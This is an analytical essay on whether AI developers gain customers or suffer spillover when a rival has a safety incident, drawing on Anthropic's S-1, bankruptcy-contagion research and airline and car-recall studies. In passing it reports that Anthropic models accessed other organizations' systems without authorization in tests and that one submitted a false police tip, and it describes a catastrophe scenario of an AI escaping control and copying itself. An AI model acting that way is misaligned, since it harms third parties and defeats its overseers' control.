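# Safety as a Selling Point and Shared Fate among AI Developers: When a Rival's Failure Helps or Hurts

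## What does it mean to compete on safety, and what does it mean to share a fate?

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the AI model Claude, is one of a handful of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. On October 26, 2026, it filed a Form S-1 for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. US law requires a company filing for an IPO to tell investors about its risks, and Anthropic included an accident at another company among them. It wrote that even if its own models did no harm, "a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI" could damage the whole industry's reputation, bring on a public backlash and sweeping regulation, and hurt its own business. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026), an Associated Press article, quotes that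 passage and also reports that Anthropic courts business customers by emphasizing how seriously it takes safety.

A developer can attract customers with a reputation for safety and still be hurt by a rival's accident, which Anthropic lists as bad news, because customers make two decisions. They decide whether to use AI at all, and for how much of their work, and they decide whose AI to use. A reputation for care helps a developer with the second decision, but an accident anywhere may lead a customer to give up on AI, and then the reputation doesn't help. Regulation adds to the harm, since the rules that legislators write after an accident tend to bind careful and careless developers alike.

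Suppose a small town has three sushi restaurants, and one of them makes forty diners ill. Some of its regulars go to one of the other two instead. This is switching, in which customers leave the firm that failed for one of its competitors. Other people, including some who had never eaten at the restaurant at fault, stop eating raw fish for a while, and the other two restaurants lose their business. This is spillover, which is harm to firms that did not fail, because customers or investors now think less of the whole group.

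Shared fate is the wider condition in which one firm's failure harms the others too. Spillover is one possible cause. Another is regulation, since the town council might order every restaurant to freeze its fish before serving it, which costs all of them money. The three restaurants may also buy from the same wholesaler, in which case the bad tuna is already in the other two kitchens (engineers call this a common-cause failure). Safety differentiation means competing by being, or seeming, safer than rivals. One of the innocent restaurants might do this by installing a glass-walled kitchen and putting a hygiene certificate in the window. The certificate may well win over diners who would otherwise have gone next door, but it probably does much less for people who have sworn off sushi. The restaurant can therefore gain some customers and lose others on the same evening, and we can't tell from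 the definitions alone which matters more.

Frontier developers are more exposed than restaurants to a general fall in demand. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, noted that Anthropic has committed to huge payments for computing power, some of them due regardless of demand, while its customers can cut their usage fairly quickly. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, cited an amended version of the filing that listed $895.4 billion of computing commitments and third-quarter 2026 revenue of $17.0 billion. The commitments are more than fifty times that quarter's revenue, though they fall due over a longer period. Customers who can cut usage quickly can presumably also move it to a competitor quickly, so a developer can both gain when a rival's customers switch and lose from spillover.

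The developers also do business with each other. Ortutay reported that Anthropic relies on a few customers for much of its revenue. They include Microsoft and SpaceX, which owns the rival developer xAI. Anthropic could therefore lose sales if a competitor that buys from it gets into trouble.

The warning in the S-1 is a disclosure of a risk, not a forecast. Companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks, as the IPO expert Jay Ritter pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. They have a good legal reason to, since investors who lose money will find it harder to sue over a danger the company disclosed. Even so, Anthropic's list is long, at 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX. The passage about other developers is decent evidence that Anthropic and its lawyers found this kind of harm plausible enough to write down, but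 it doesn't estimate how likely or how large the harm would be. Ortutay's remark about business customers is also limited, because it describes how Anthropic sells but not whether the buyers care.

### The developers and their claims about safety

Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021, and the company calls itself an "AI safety and research company", according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. In a letter to prospective shareholders that Ortutay quoted, the founders say they started the company in large part to "help the world realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers".

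They also built the claim into the company's legal form. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake, generally has the power to elect a majority of the board. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argued that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that it looks like a body for good governance in general, with no special bearing on AI safety.

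Anthropic is still the clearest example of a safety-branded developer, meaning one that presents its greater care about safety as a reason to choose it. Its rivals also make claims about safety, which differ considerably from each other. OpenAI's 2018 charter commits it to making advanced AI benefit all of humanity. Google DeepMind, the laboratory behind Google's Gemini models, says its mission is to build AI responsibly. When Elon Musk launched xAI in 2023, he argued that an AI curious enough about the universe would find humanity too interesting to destroy. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued in 2024 that openly released models would be safer than closed ones because more people could inspect them.

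Publishing a safety framework does little to set an AI developer apart. A safety framework is a developer's policy on which tests and safeguards its models need at given levels of capability, for instance once a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. If nearly every serious competitor has a framework, any real difference must lie in what the policy commits the company to and whether the company keeps to it, both of which are harder for a buyer to see.

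AI developers' tone on safety varies with the audience. *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, records OpenAI's response to the institute's survey that it "continues to improve incident response programs across key areas of its operations". This is standard corporate security language that most large software companies could use. Anthropic's tone shifts too. Mowshowitz complained that in the S-1 Anthropic wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company, and that it plays down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If that reading is right, Anthropic stresses its caution to the businesses that buy Claude and plays it down for investors who might worry about the expense.

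Caution isn't the obvious explanation for Anthropic's commercial success, either. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put the company ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX in June, largely because of its early focus on business customers. Anthropic itself told investors that its success depends in large part on developing the best frontier models. Mills pointed to Anthropic's concession that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" matching safety measures. A developer that competes on safety also competes on capability, and it can't always do both.

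A reputation for caution can also hurt a developer in ways that its rivals escape. Anthropic told investors that its public positions on AI safety and regulation could bring it "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", and that it might face enforcement that competitors in a similar position would not. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports that the company expects to keep speaking out anyway. This is close to the opposite of shared fate, since the harm would fall on one developer because it stands out.

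### Three things called safety

So far "safety" has meant at least three things: reliable and secure products, limits on what a model may be used for, and the prevention of catastrophe. Different people get hurt when each is missing, which largely determines who would pay for it.

A purchasing manager probably thinks of safety as reliability and security. The model should not invent figures in the accounts or delete the customer database, and an outsider should not be able to trick it into handing over confidential files. The customer usually bears most of the loss when a product fails in these ways, so it has a selfish reason to pay more for the better product and to leave after a bad failure. Some of the harm falls on people outside the contract. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reports that, according to Philadelphia police officials, an Anthropic model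 submitted a false tip in a homicide investigation in July 2026. A false tip can waste detectives' time whether or not their department pays for Claude.

Limits on use work differently, because the people they protect are mostly not customers. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose, objecting in particular to mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that in February 2026 President Trump announced he had told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation Anthropic is fighting in court. The refusal benefits the people whom such systems would watch or target, but it made the product worse for the customer.

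Anthropic accepts that the dispute could do it "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule, and that other customers might delay or cancel purchases, or ask for extra protection in their contracts. Some buyers may still pay for limits of this kind because they share the developer's values or don't want to be associated with surveillance. But conscience and image are weaker motives than not wanting to lose one's own data. Everyday limits, such as a refusal to write malware, also protect outsiders but burden the buyer less. An honest customer hardly notices them unless a safeguard blocks a legitimate request.

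When Anthropic's founders talk about safety, they most often mean preventing catastrophe. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) counts damage of at least billions of dollars as catastrophic, in line with Senate Bill 53, a California law on frontier AI, and describes two ways it could happen. Malicious people could learn from a model how to build weapons of mass destruction, or an AI could escape its developer's control, gather resources and copy itself. ABC News quoted Anthropic as saying that its most capable models have already shown abilities that "could provide meaningful assistance to malicious actors" who want chemical or biological weapons. It also quoted the company's admission that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people have got around them before.

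Here the victims could be anyone, so buyers who pay for safety are no better protected than those who don't. A hospital that pays extra for a model with excellent safeguards against bioweapons is just as exposed to an engineered epidemic as one that bought the cheapest model, because an attacker will look for the developer with the weakest safeguards. Economists call this kind of protection a public good. Everyone benefits whether or not they contributed, so each buyer has a reason to let the others pay.

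The developer's own liability doesn't close the gap either. Nolan reported that Anthropic told investors a catastrophic incident might cause more harm than any single insurer, and potentially "the insurance industry in the aggregate," could cover. A company that would go bankrupt long before it had compensated the victims has less financial reason to prevent the disaster than the size of the disaster would justify. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the filing contains little about the risks to everybody else. That is a fair description, though the filing's focus is partly due to its form, since an S-1 treats a catastrophe as a risk to shareholders.

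If customers won't pay to prevent catastrophe, a developer that spends heavily on prevention while its rivals don't will lose ground to them. Anthropic seems to agree. On Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, the company will host outside evaluators on its own initiative, but the rest of its program for pacing frontier development is useful only if it applies across the industry.

Work on preventing catastrophes might still win customers if a reputation for one kind of safety helps to sell another. A bank can't easily reward Anthropic for an epidemic that never happened, but it may reason that a company so worried about epidemics will also look after the bank's data. That inference is weaker than it sounds. Mills reported that four Anthropic models got into other organizations' real systems without authorization during tests. The developer best known for its caution thus had a security failure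 that harmed third parties.

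## How do the gain and the loss from a rival's accident add up?

Economists have studied a similar question, how a firm's bankruptcy affects its competitors. Lang and Stulz (1992), in *Contagion and Competitive Intraindustry Effects of Bankruptcy Announcements*, separated two effects. In the contagion effect, investors take the bankruptcy as bad news about the whole industry, and the competitors' shares fall. In the competitive effect, investors expect the competitors to pick up the bankrupt firm's business, and their shares rise. These effects correspond roughly to spillover and switching, as investors see them.

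Lang and Stulz used an event study, a method that compares a share price with what it would normally have been. Suppose a company's shares usually rise 1% when the whole market rises 1%. If the market rises 1% on the day a competitor files for bankruptcy and the company's shares don't move, the estimated effect is −1%. That is about the average loss Lang and Stulz found for competitors in US data from 1970 to 1989. But an event study measures only the net effect. A 1% loss could be a 1% loss from contagion with no competitive gain, or a 4% loss from contagion with a 3% competitive gain.

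Competitors gained in industries that had little debt and were highly concentrated, meaning that a few firms made most of the sales. Concentration matters because it determines how many firms share the failed firm's customers. If one of three sushi restaurants in a city closes, the other two may each become 50% busier and can probably raise their prices too, whereas a restaurant that closes in a city with five hundred others leaves each of them only a handful of extra diners.

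Competitors fare worse when they are similar to the failed firm. Lang and Stulz found larger losses in industries where competitors' share prices usually moved closely with the bankrupt firm's. Such firms probably depend on the same customers, suppliers or technology, so investors can learn something about the others from one firm's failure. Losses were also larger in industries with a lot of debt. If a company is worth $100 million and owes $80 million, a $2 million fall in its value costs shareholders 10% of their stake, compared with 2% if it had no debt. Debt magnifies gains in the same way, so this can't be the whole explanation. An indebted firm may also struggle to raise the money it needs to expand and take on a failed rival's customers.

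Later research supports the part about similarity fairly well. Helwege and Zhang (2014), in *Financial Firm Bankruptcy and Contagion*, studied failing financial firms and excluded competitors that had lent them money, to keep direct loan losses out of the result. The damage was greater for competitors in the same place or the same line of business, though not very large. Arthurs, Cho and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of Bankruptcy on Rivals*, found worse contagion where the bankrupt firm and its competitors had more technology in common, which is the closest of these results to the situation of AI developers.

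The evidence on concentration is more mixed. *Industry contagion in loan spreads* (2012) reports that companies pay more to borrow around the time of a competitor's bankruptcy, but that the increase is smaller in concentrated industries, as Lang and Stulz would predict. Kennedy (2000), in *The Effect of Bankruptcy Filings on Rivals' Operating Performance*, found that rivals' revenues and profit margins fell briefly around 51 large bankruptcies, and that market structure made little difference to the margins.

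The largest of these studies, Jindal and Slotegraaf's *Effects of advertising and R&D on spillovers from a rival's bankruptcy* (2023), covered 542 bankruptcies and 4,923 observations of competitors. The competitors' average loss on the day of the announcement was only 0.21%. Neither concentration nor similarity had a statistically significant effect on its own.

Even within one industry, a rival's bankruptcy can help or hurt the surviving firms. Cheng and McDonald found in *Industry structure and ripple effects of bankruptcy announcements* that surviving airlines gained from bankruptcies while surviving railroads lost, and they attributed the difference to market structure. But Jindal and Slotegraaf note that shares in American, Continental and Delta fell by 6 to 7% when United Airlines filed for bankruptcy.

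AI developers only partly fit the description of the industries that gained. Economists measure concentration by adding up the squares of firms' market shares, which gives 1 for a monopoly and nearly 0 for a market of many tiny firms. US antitrust guidelines from 2010 called anything above 0.25 highly concentrated. Nolan (2026) reported Sensor Tower's estimate that at the end of May ChatGPT had 46.4% of the AI assistant market, Google's Gemini 27.7% and Claude about 10.3%. Those three shares alone give 0.30, which is above that threshold. But developers use similar technology, and Anthropic's computing commitments burden it much as debt would.

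Bankruptcy is also an imperfect stand-in for an accident. Customers who learn that a firm has run out of money may still want its kind of product, but after an accident they know that the product can hurt somebody. Crashes and product recalls are better stand-ins, and researchers have measured their effects on competitors too.

### A model with two firms

A small model makes it easier to see what the answer depends on. It is an illustration, and its numbers are not estimates. Firm A has *a* customers and its rival B has *b*. B has an accident and loses a fraction *x* of its customers. Of the customers who leave, a fraction *d* go to A, which economists call the diversion ratio. Meanwhile A loses a fraction *c* of its own customers, who have gone off the product altogether. A's net change in customers is

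*dxb* − *ca*

where *dxb* is the gain from switching and *ca* is the loss from spillover. New regulation would hurt A as well, and the simplest way to include it is to treat it as a higher *c*.

Suppose A has 30 customers and B has 40. After an accident at B, a quarter of B's customers leave and 40% of those go to A, so B loses 10 customers and A gains 4. If A loses 5% of its own customers, or 1.5, it comes out 2.5 ahead. If it loses 20%, or 6, it ends up 2 behind. A breaks even when *c* equals *dxb*/*a*, which is 4/30 in this example, so the accident hurts A on balance only if A loses more than about 13% of its own customers.

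If a more serious accident raises *x* and *c* in the same proportion, A's gain or loss gets bigger, but a gain doesn't become a loss or the reverse. Whether A gains or loses depends on how fast its customers leave compared with B's. With these numbers, A loses on balance if its customers leave at more than 53% of the rate B's do. A very shocking accident may push A past that threshold, because B's losses stop growing once all its customers have left, while A's can still grow.

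B's size matters too. Suppose B has 40 of 100 customers and the other developers have the remaining 60. Of the 10 customers who leave B, 8 still want AI, and they spread across the other developers in proportion to size. A has 30 of the 60, so it gets 4, which could explain a diversion ratio of 0.4. A developer half as big as A would get 2, but it would also have half as many customers to lose, so its break-even point would still be 13%.

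But if B is small, the other developers have few customers to gain. The break-even point is about 17% for an accident at ChatGPT and about 2% for one at Claude, using the market shares Nolan reported and again assuming that a quarter of the customers leave and four-fifths of those pick another developer. An accident at a small developer therefore brings the others almost only losses, unless their customers never hear about it.

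### What is it worth to prevent the accident?

Now suppose A can make B's accident less likely, for instance by telling B about a security hole. If A lowers the probability by Δp, its expected gain is

Δp(*ca* − *dxb*)

The two terms have changed places because A now avoids the spillover and gives up the customers who would have switched. The result is positive only if A would lose more customers to spillover than it would gain from switching. If spillover would lose A 20% of its customers, A gains an expected 0.2 customers by cutting the chance of the accident by ten percentage points. If spillover would lose it only 5%, A loses an expected 0.25 customers from the same cut, even if the help itself is free.

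B has a much stronger reason than A to prevent B's accident. B would lose 10 customers, so the same ten-point cut in risk saves it one customer on average, five times what the cut is worth to A in the more favorable case. If money were the only obstacle, B ought to pay for the safeguard itself. A's help matters mainly when A knows something that B doesn't, or when B underestimates the danger.

A reputation for safety can weaken A's motive to help. Customers who leave B because of an accident are likely to look for a developer they think is safer, which raises *d*. A's own customers may believe that A would have prevented such an accident, which lowers *c*. In the case where A loses 20% of its customers, it ends up 2 behind. If a good reputation raises *d* from 0.4 to 0.6 and lowers *c* from 0.2 to 0.1, A gains 6 customers and loses 3, so it ends up 3 ahead. The change in reputation alone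 removes A's commercial reason to prevent the accident and gives it a commercial reason not to.

This result gives reason to doubt that competition on safety will make the whole industry safer. A developer still has strong reason to prevent its own accidents, especially if its reputation depends on doing so. But the better its reputation protects it from the effects of other developers' accidents, the less it gains from preventing those accidents.

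A safety-branded developer may, however, attract the customers who worry most about AI. They could be the first to give up on AI after a bad accident anywhere, in which case the developer's reputation raises *c*. The formula also counts only customers, so a negative number doesn't mean that A would keep quiet about a security hole. Its staff may care about the people who would get hurt, and its silence could itself become a scandal.

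### What the simple model leaves out

The accident may reveal that A has the same fault. So far *c* has covered customers who merely think less of AI, but their doubts may be justified. Suppose there is a 30% chance that A's model has the same fault as B's, and that A would then lose a further quarter of its customers. On average A would lose 2.25 customers this way, which nearly cancels its gain of 2.5 in the favorable case. The chance to find the fault and fix it before A has an accident of its own partly offsets this loss.

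Different developers' models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) put questions from ten sets of benchmarks to 38 language models, five times each, and counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer. After correcting for chance and for wrong answers that nearly every model tends to give, they found that models still agreed on wrong answers more often than expected. This excess was about half as large among the pairs whose writing differed most in its underlying patterns as among the most similar pairs.

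*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports more dramatic figures, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions (1 would be a perfect correlation). But these figures overstate how alike the models are, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. Errors measured this way would be correlated even if the models had nothing in common. Tieman and Markou's correction makes their evidence better, though a wrong answer on a science quiz is very different from a security failure.

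The model also treats the number of customers as fixed, but many businesses that will buy AI haven't done so yet. Suppose 50 more businesses are about to buy AI for the first time, and A would normally win 15 of them. If the accident puts off a tenth of these newcomers, A loses 1.5 future customers, and its gain of 2.5 shrinks to 1. If it puts off a quarter, A has a net loss of 1.25 customers. Some newcomers who would have chosen B may choose A instead, which would reduce A's loss.

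Jindal and Slotegraaf's results also suggest that industry growth can help or hurt a failed firm's competitors, depending on how much they advertise. They argued that the failed firm's customers are more likely to stay in the market if the industry is growing, and they found that heavy advertising helped competitors in growing industries and hurt them in shrinking ones. For a competitor that didn't advertise at all, though, faster growth went with a bigger loss.

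How much future growth AI developers could lose depends on who their customers are. In *2026* (2026), Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, puts business spending on deploying AI at $177 billion, more than four times the figure a year earlier. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), using data from the corporate card provider Ramp, reports that more than half of businesses were paying for AI by September 2026. But in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, Kharazian (2026) uses Ramp's figures to show that spending rose just 1.65% between September and October, a pace of about 22% a year.

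Households are at a much earlier stage. Michigan Public (2026) reported that only about 3% of them were paying for AI in February, based on Bank of America Institute data on the bank's customers. Most of the people who may one day pay for a chatbot therefore don't yet, and an accident could put them off before they pay any developer.

When several firms would benefit from preventing B's accident, each may leave the work to the others. If the earlier case in which A ends up 2 customers behind also included a third developer, C, that is just like A, cutting the chance of the accident by ten points would be worth 0.2 customers each to A and C. If the help costs as much as 0.3 customers are worth, neither will pay for it alone, although it is worth 0.4 to them together. If it costs only 0.15, either would be willing to pay, but each would rather the other did. This free-rider problem gets worse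 as the number of developers grows and each one's share of the benefit shrinks.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models developers choosing how fast to advance. A catastrophe at any developer destroys the prospects of all of them, but each developer considers only the part of the danger it adds that falls on itself. In Gan's main example, three racing developers get through the most dangerous stretch in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. If only one developer slows down, the others slow only part of the way, and most of the benefit is lost.

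The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Free-riding explains only part of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, because developers would still want to win even if they stopped free-riding. Gan attributes 65% of the gap to the prize for arriving first, or 44% if the danger is lower to begin with.

A catastrophe leaves no customers to win. In the formula, *d* falls to 0 and *c* rises to 1, so A loses all 30 of its customers however good its reputation was. Reducing the chance of a catastrophe by Δp is worth 30Δp customers to A, fifteen times as much as the same reduction for the ordinary accident that would lose it 2. Even a developer that gains from its rivals' ordinary accidents may therefore want those rivals to be safer. Suppose A gains 2.5 customers from each ordinary accident, and one safeguard would cut the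 chance of ordinary accidents and catastrophes in the same proportion. Helping B adopt it benefits A overall if catastrophes are more than a twelfth as likely as ordinary accidents. That condition is hard to meet, so A should prefer to help with safeguards aimed specifically at catastrophes.

A common fate doesn't guarantee caution, either. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each lose profit when the other advances and lose everything if a disaster strikes. Both firms are in danger once the more advanced one gets ahead of what safety research can handle. When the danger is low, racing is the only stable outcome of the kind the paper mainly studies, in which firms respond to the current situation. When the danger is high, the firms hold back voluntarily. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Holding back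 is harder when firms can hide their progress, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before anyone notices. The firms in this model care only about profit, and Fudenberg and Koh point out that restraint would be easier if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else.

### Which of these quantities has anyone measured?

The sizes of the developers, *a* and *b*, are relatively easy to estimate. Kharazian reported that in October 2026, 44.8% of the businesses in Ramp's data paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI. Since only 56.8% paid any AI company, at least 28.6% paid both, which is about 70% of OpenAI's customers there. These businesses may switch just by sending more work to a supplier they already have, which a count of customers would not show. Dollars are a better measure of *a* and *b*, especially since 1% of businesses account for 80% of the two developers' revenue in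 Ramp's data.

Consumers pay for more than one developer's AI less often, at least if they subscribe to ChatGPT. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention*, an analysis of US shoppers' emailed receipts, found that only about 6% of people paying for ChatGPT at the end of 2025 were also paying for Claude. The share was higher among Google's paid AI subscribers, 24.5% of whom also paid for Claude in the first half of 2026, according to YipitData's *37.8% of Google Paid AI Subscribers Also Paid a Rival*.

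The same receipts show how many customers leave in normal times. Over six months, ChatGPT lost 27.5% of the subscribers who also paid for Claude and 19.6% of the rest. An estimate of *x* has to subtract these ordinary departures, which would have happened without an accident.

The little evidence on *d* comes from product releases, not accidents. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) tracked daily use of AI models from January to April 2025 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can choose among hundreds of models. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its own older model dropped, and use of competitors' models didn't visibly change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash grew quickly without an obvious drop in use of other models, which suggests that it brought new demand into the market. If AI models are such poor substitutes for each other, *d* may be low. But these models are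 long out of date, and customers who ignore a competitor's new release might still switch to that competitor after a disaster at their current provider.

Receipts could provide more direct evidence. YipitData looked at people who canceled YouTube TV, a television streaming service, during a programming blackout. Within 90 days, 10.3% of them had joined a competitor, compared with 5.0% of a similar group the year before, so the blackout sent only about 5% of them to competitors. Almost half eventually came back. The same comparison after an accident at an AI developer would give *d* and a sense of how long the switching lasts.

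None of these figures measures *c*, the number the whole argument depends on. It is hard to measure in a growing market, because a developer can lose customers to spillover and still report an increase. According to The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026), card data showed 75% more consumers paying for Claude in June than in January. A 5% loss would be easy to miss in a rise that large, and we can't tell from the total whether the new subscribers came from ChatGPT or had never paid for AI before. To find *c*, someone would have to estimate how fast Claude would have grown without its rival's accident. The probability of an accident, and how much one developer can lower it for another, are still guesses.

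## What happened to competitors after accidents in aviation, car making and robotaxis?

Airlines and car makers have had far more accidents than AI developers, so researchers have been better able to estimate how a company's competitors would have done if its accident had not happened. There is less data on robotaxi companies, but they resemble AI developers in that their technology is new, the public is still deciding whether to trust it, and one company, Waymo, has a reputation for being more careful than the rest.

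### Airlines

After a plane crash, switching and spillover may cancel out in other airlines' share prices, which may be why some early research found no effect. Havelaar (2018), in *The Effect of Aviation Disasters on the Stock Market*, reports that a 1987 study by Chance and Ferris found no significant reaction among the other airlines, and that later researchers blamed this on a failure to separate the two effects.

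Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998), in *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes*, separated them by looking at routes. Passengers who avoid the crashed airline need another one that flies to the same places, so switching should mostly help airlines whose routes overlap with those of the airline that crashed. Fear of flying should hurt all of them. For each airline that had not crashed, the researchers took the abnormal return, which is the effect that an event study estimates, and fitted an equation of the form

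abnormal return = *α* + *β* × overlap

An airline with no routes in common with the crashed one has an overlap of zero, so its expected return is *α*. It has no passengers to gain from the crashed airline, so a negative *α* indicates spillover. A positive *β* means that airlines with more overlap do better, which indicates switching. As a made-up example, suppose *α* is −1%, *β* is 2% and overlap runs from 0 to 1. An airline with no shared routes loses 1%, one with an overlap of 0.5 breaks even, and one with complete overlap gains 1%.

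Bosch and colleagues found evidence of both effects in US data from 1978 to 1996. The sample was small (22 crashes), according to Spruit's master's thesis *From Airplane Crash to Stock Price Crash* (2016), which collects the results of this research. The crashed airlines' own shares fell by 2.67% over three days. The method may also understate switching. Airlines that fly the same routes as the crashed airline use the same airports and air traffic controllers, so passengers may be more afraid of flying with them than with an airline on the other side of the country. That extra fear would lower *β* and hide some of the gain from switching.

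The death toll matters as well. Ho, Qiu and Tang (2013), in *Do airlines always suffer from crashes?*, found that other airlines gain after crashes with few deaths and lose after large disasters. They studied 113 crashes of US airlines, whose own shares fell by 1.58% on the day and by 2.94% over the following 25 days. Spruit gives these figures for the airlines that had not crashed:

| Deaths in the crash | Other airlines' abnormal return |
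|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | +1.27% after 10 days, +1.25% after 25 days |
| 10 to 99 | Between −0.52% and −1.38%, over periods of 2 to 25 days |
| 100 or more | −1.01% after 1 day, −0.77% after 4 days |

The change from gains to losses is more informative than the exact percentages because it suggests that fear of flying grows faster with the death toll than passengers' reluctance to use the airline at fault. If both grew in proportion, a gain would stay a gain. But crashes with over a hundred deaths hurt the other airlines only about as much as those with a few dozen, and the significant losses that Spruit lists for them cover only the first few days. The gains after small crashes are a little less certain because they took longer to appear, and a lot of other news can move an airline's shares in ten days.

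More recent crashes seem to affect competitors less. Havelaar studied 36 fatal crashes around the world between October 2001 and April 2018. The airlines involved lost about 3.2%, while neither their main competitors nor other airlines reacted significantly in the first few days. But Havelaar couldn't get worldwide route data and relied on a commercial database's lists of competitors, which are a much cruder guide to which airlines will pick up the passengers. This makes it hard to tell whether the two effects had become weaker or were still canceling each other out.

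Akyildirim, Corbet and colleagues studied 610 incidents from 1995 to 2019 in *The Financial Market Effects of International Aviation Disasters* and reported contagion to the rest of the sector. Part of their evidence is that, for crashes before 2010, the airline's shares moved less closely with the sector's afterwards. That could just as well mean that investors thought the trouble was limited to that airline.

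Share prices reflect what investors expect passengers to do. Research on fares and passenger numbers from 1984 to 1997 measured passengers' behavior more directly and found less switching. After a crash at a large airline, other large airlines did not gain its passengers, and small airlines lost some of their own. The other large airlines also did not start price wars to win the customers of the airline that had crashed. One explanation is mutual forbearance, in which companies that meet in many markets avoid competing aggressively because each could retaliate later. Small airlines, however, raised their fares after a crash at another small airline, perhaps because they looked safer than that airline and expected some of its passengers to switch.

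These results are hard to reconcile with the route study, at least for large airlines. Investors may have expected passengers to switch airlines when they didn't, or too few may have switched to show up in the passenger numbers. The switching may also have been brief. *Post-crash airline pricing* (Zotova, 2017) compared Alaska Airlines' fares with its competitors' after the crash of Flight 261 in 2000, and found that Alaska's fell relative to theirs only in the months right after the crash. If the airline at fault can charge its usual prices again within a year, its competitors probably don't keep any gains for long.

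An accident at one airline can still hurt its competitors. In January 2025 an American Airlines regional jet collided with a military helicopter near Washington, killing 67 people, and at least half a dozen other crashes and near misses followed. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that ticket sales fell at the start of the year, which contributed to lower financial expectations at the major US airlines. *Fear Of Flying Is Pushing Ticket Sales Down* (Isidore, 2025) reported that Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, linked weaker demand to both American's crash and Delta's own non-fatal crash in Toronto. This fits Ho and colleagues' results for crashes with 10 to 99 deaths. But executives would rather blame a weak quarter on a rival's accident than on their own decisions, and when several airlines have accidents close together, it is hard to tell what effect any one accident had.

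### Car recalls and the Volkswagen scandal

Car makers recall defective models fairly often, so researchers have many more cases to study. In *Halo (Spillover) Effects in Social Media*, Borah and Tellis (2016) tracked online complaints about 48 car models during a series of recalls. They used vector autoregression, a method that predicts each variable from the recent values of all the variables. Researchers can use it to test whether a rise in complaints about one maker's small car tends to come before a rise in complaints about another's.

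Negative talk about one car model often spread to its rivals. Ames, in *Brands May Suffer Impact from Rivals' Bad Press*, reports that for models from Toyota, Honda, Nissan and Chrysler, between 67% and 74% of the effect of negative talk was shared with at least one other brand. A 1% rise in concerns about a rival's model cost a car about $3.8 million a month in sales. The effect was strongest between brands from the same country, and stronger from a dominant brand to a weaker one than the other way round. One limit of the method is that if a news program about car safety made people complain first about Toyota and a few days later about Honda, it would look as though the complaints had spread from one to the other.

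Recalls can also help competitors. Giannetti and Srinivasan (2021), in *The cloud and its silver lining*, examined sales of 124 car models in the United States from 2006 to 2015, a period with 559 recalls large enough to be included in the study. To isolate the effect of other models' recalls, they excluded any model recalled in the previous year. Recalls of other models from the same brand reduced a car's sales. Recalls by other companies from the same country increased them, nearly the opposite of what one would expect from Borah and Tellis.

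They explain the increase by saying that buyers who rule out one car look for a similar one. Someone who wanted a Toyota Camry probably wanted a comfortable, reliable Japanese sedan, so a Honda Accord is the obvious replacement. After Toyota's recalls for accelerator problems in 2010, Camry sales fell 20% and the Accord outsold it. Coming from the same country can therefore make two cars seem like good substitutes without making buyers think they share a fault. Giannetti and Srinivasan argue that buyers are right not to assume a shared fault, since different companies from one country don't necessarily use the same suppliers or processes.

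People can complain about Japanese cars in general and still buy one, which may explain part of the disagreement. It can't explain all of it, because Borah and Tellis did link complaints to sales. Giannetti and Srinivasan note that Borah and Tellis also found that complaints after a recall raised sales of the closest rival from another country. The two papers' findings conflict on the direction of the effect within a country.

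Buyers can also be wrong about which cars share a fault. After Toyota's recall, General Motors (GM) advertised some of its brands heavily to Toyota's customers. Some of those cars used the same accelerator pedal, according to Fang, Astvansh and colleagues (2024). A customer who switched to GM for safety could have bought a car with the pedal they were trying to avoid.

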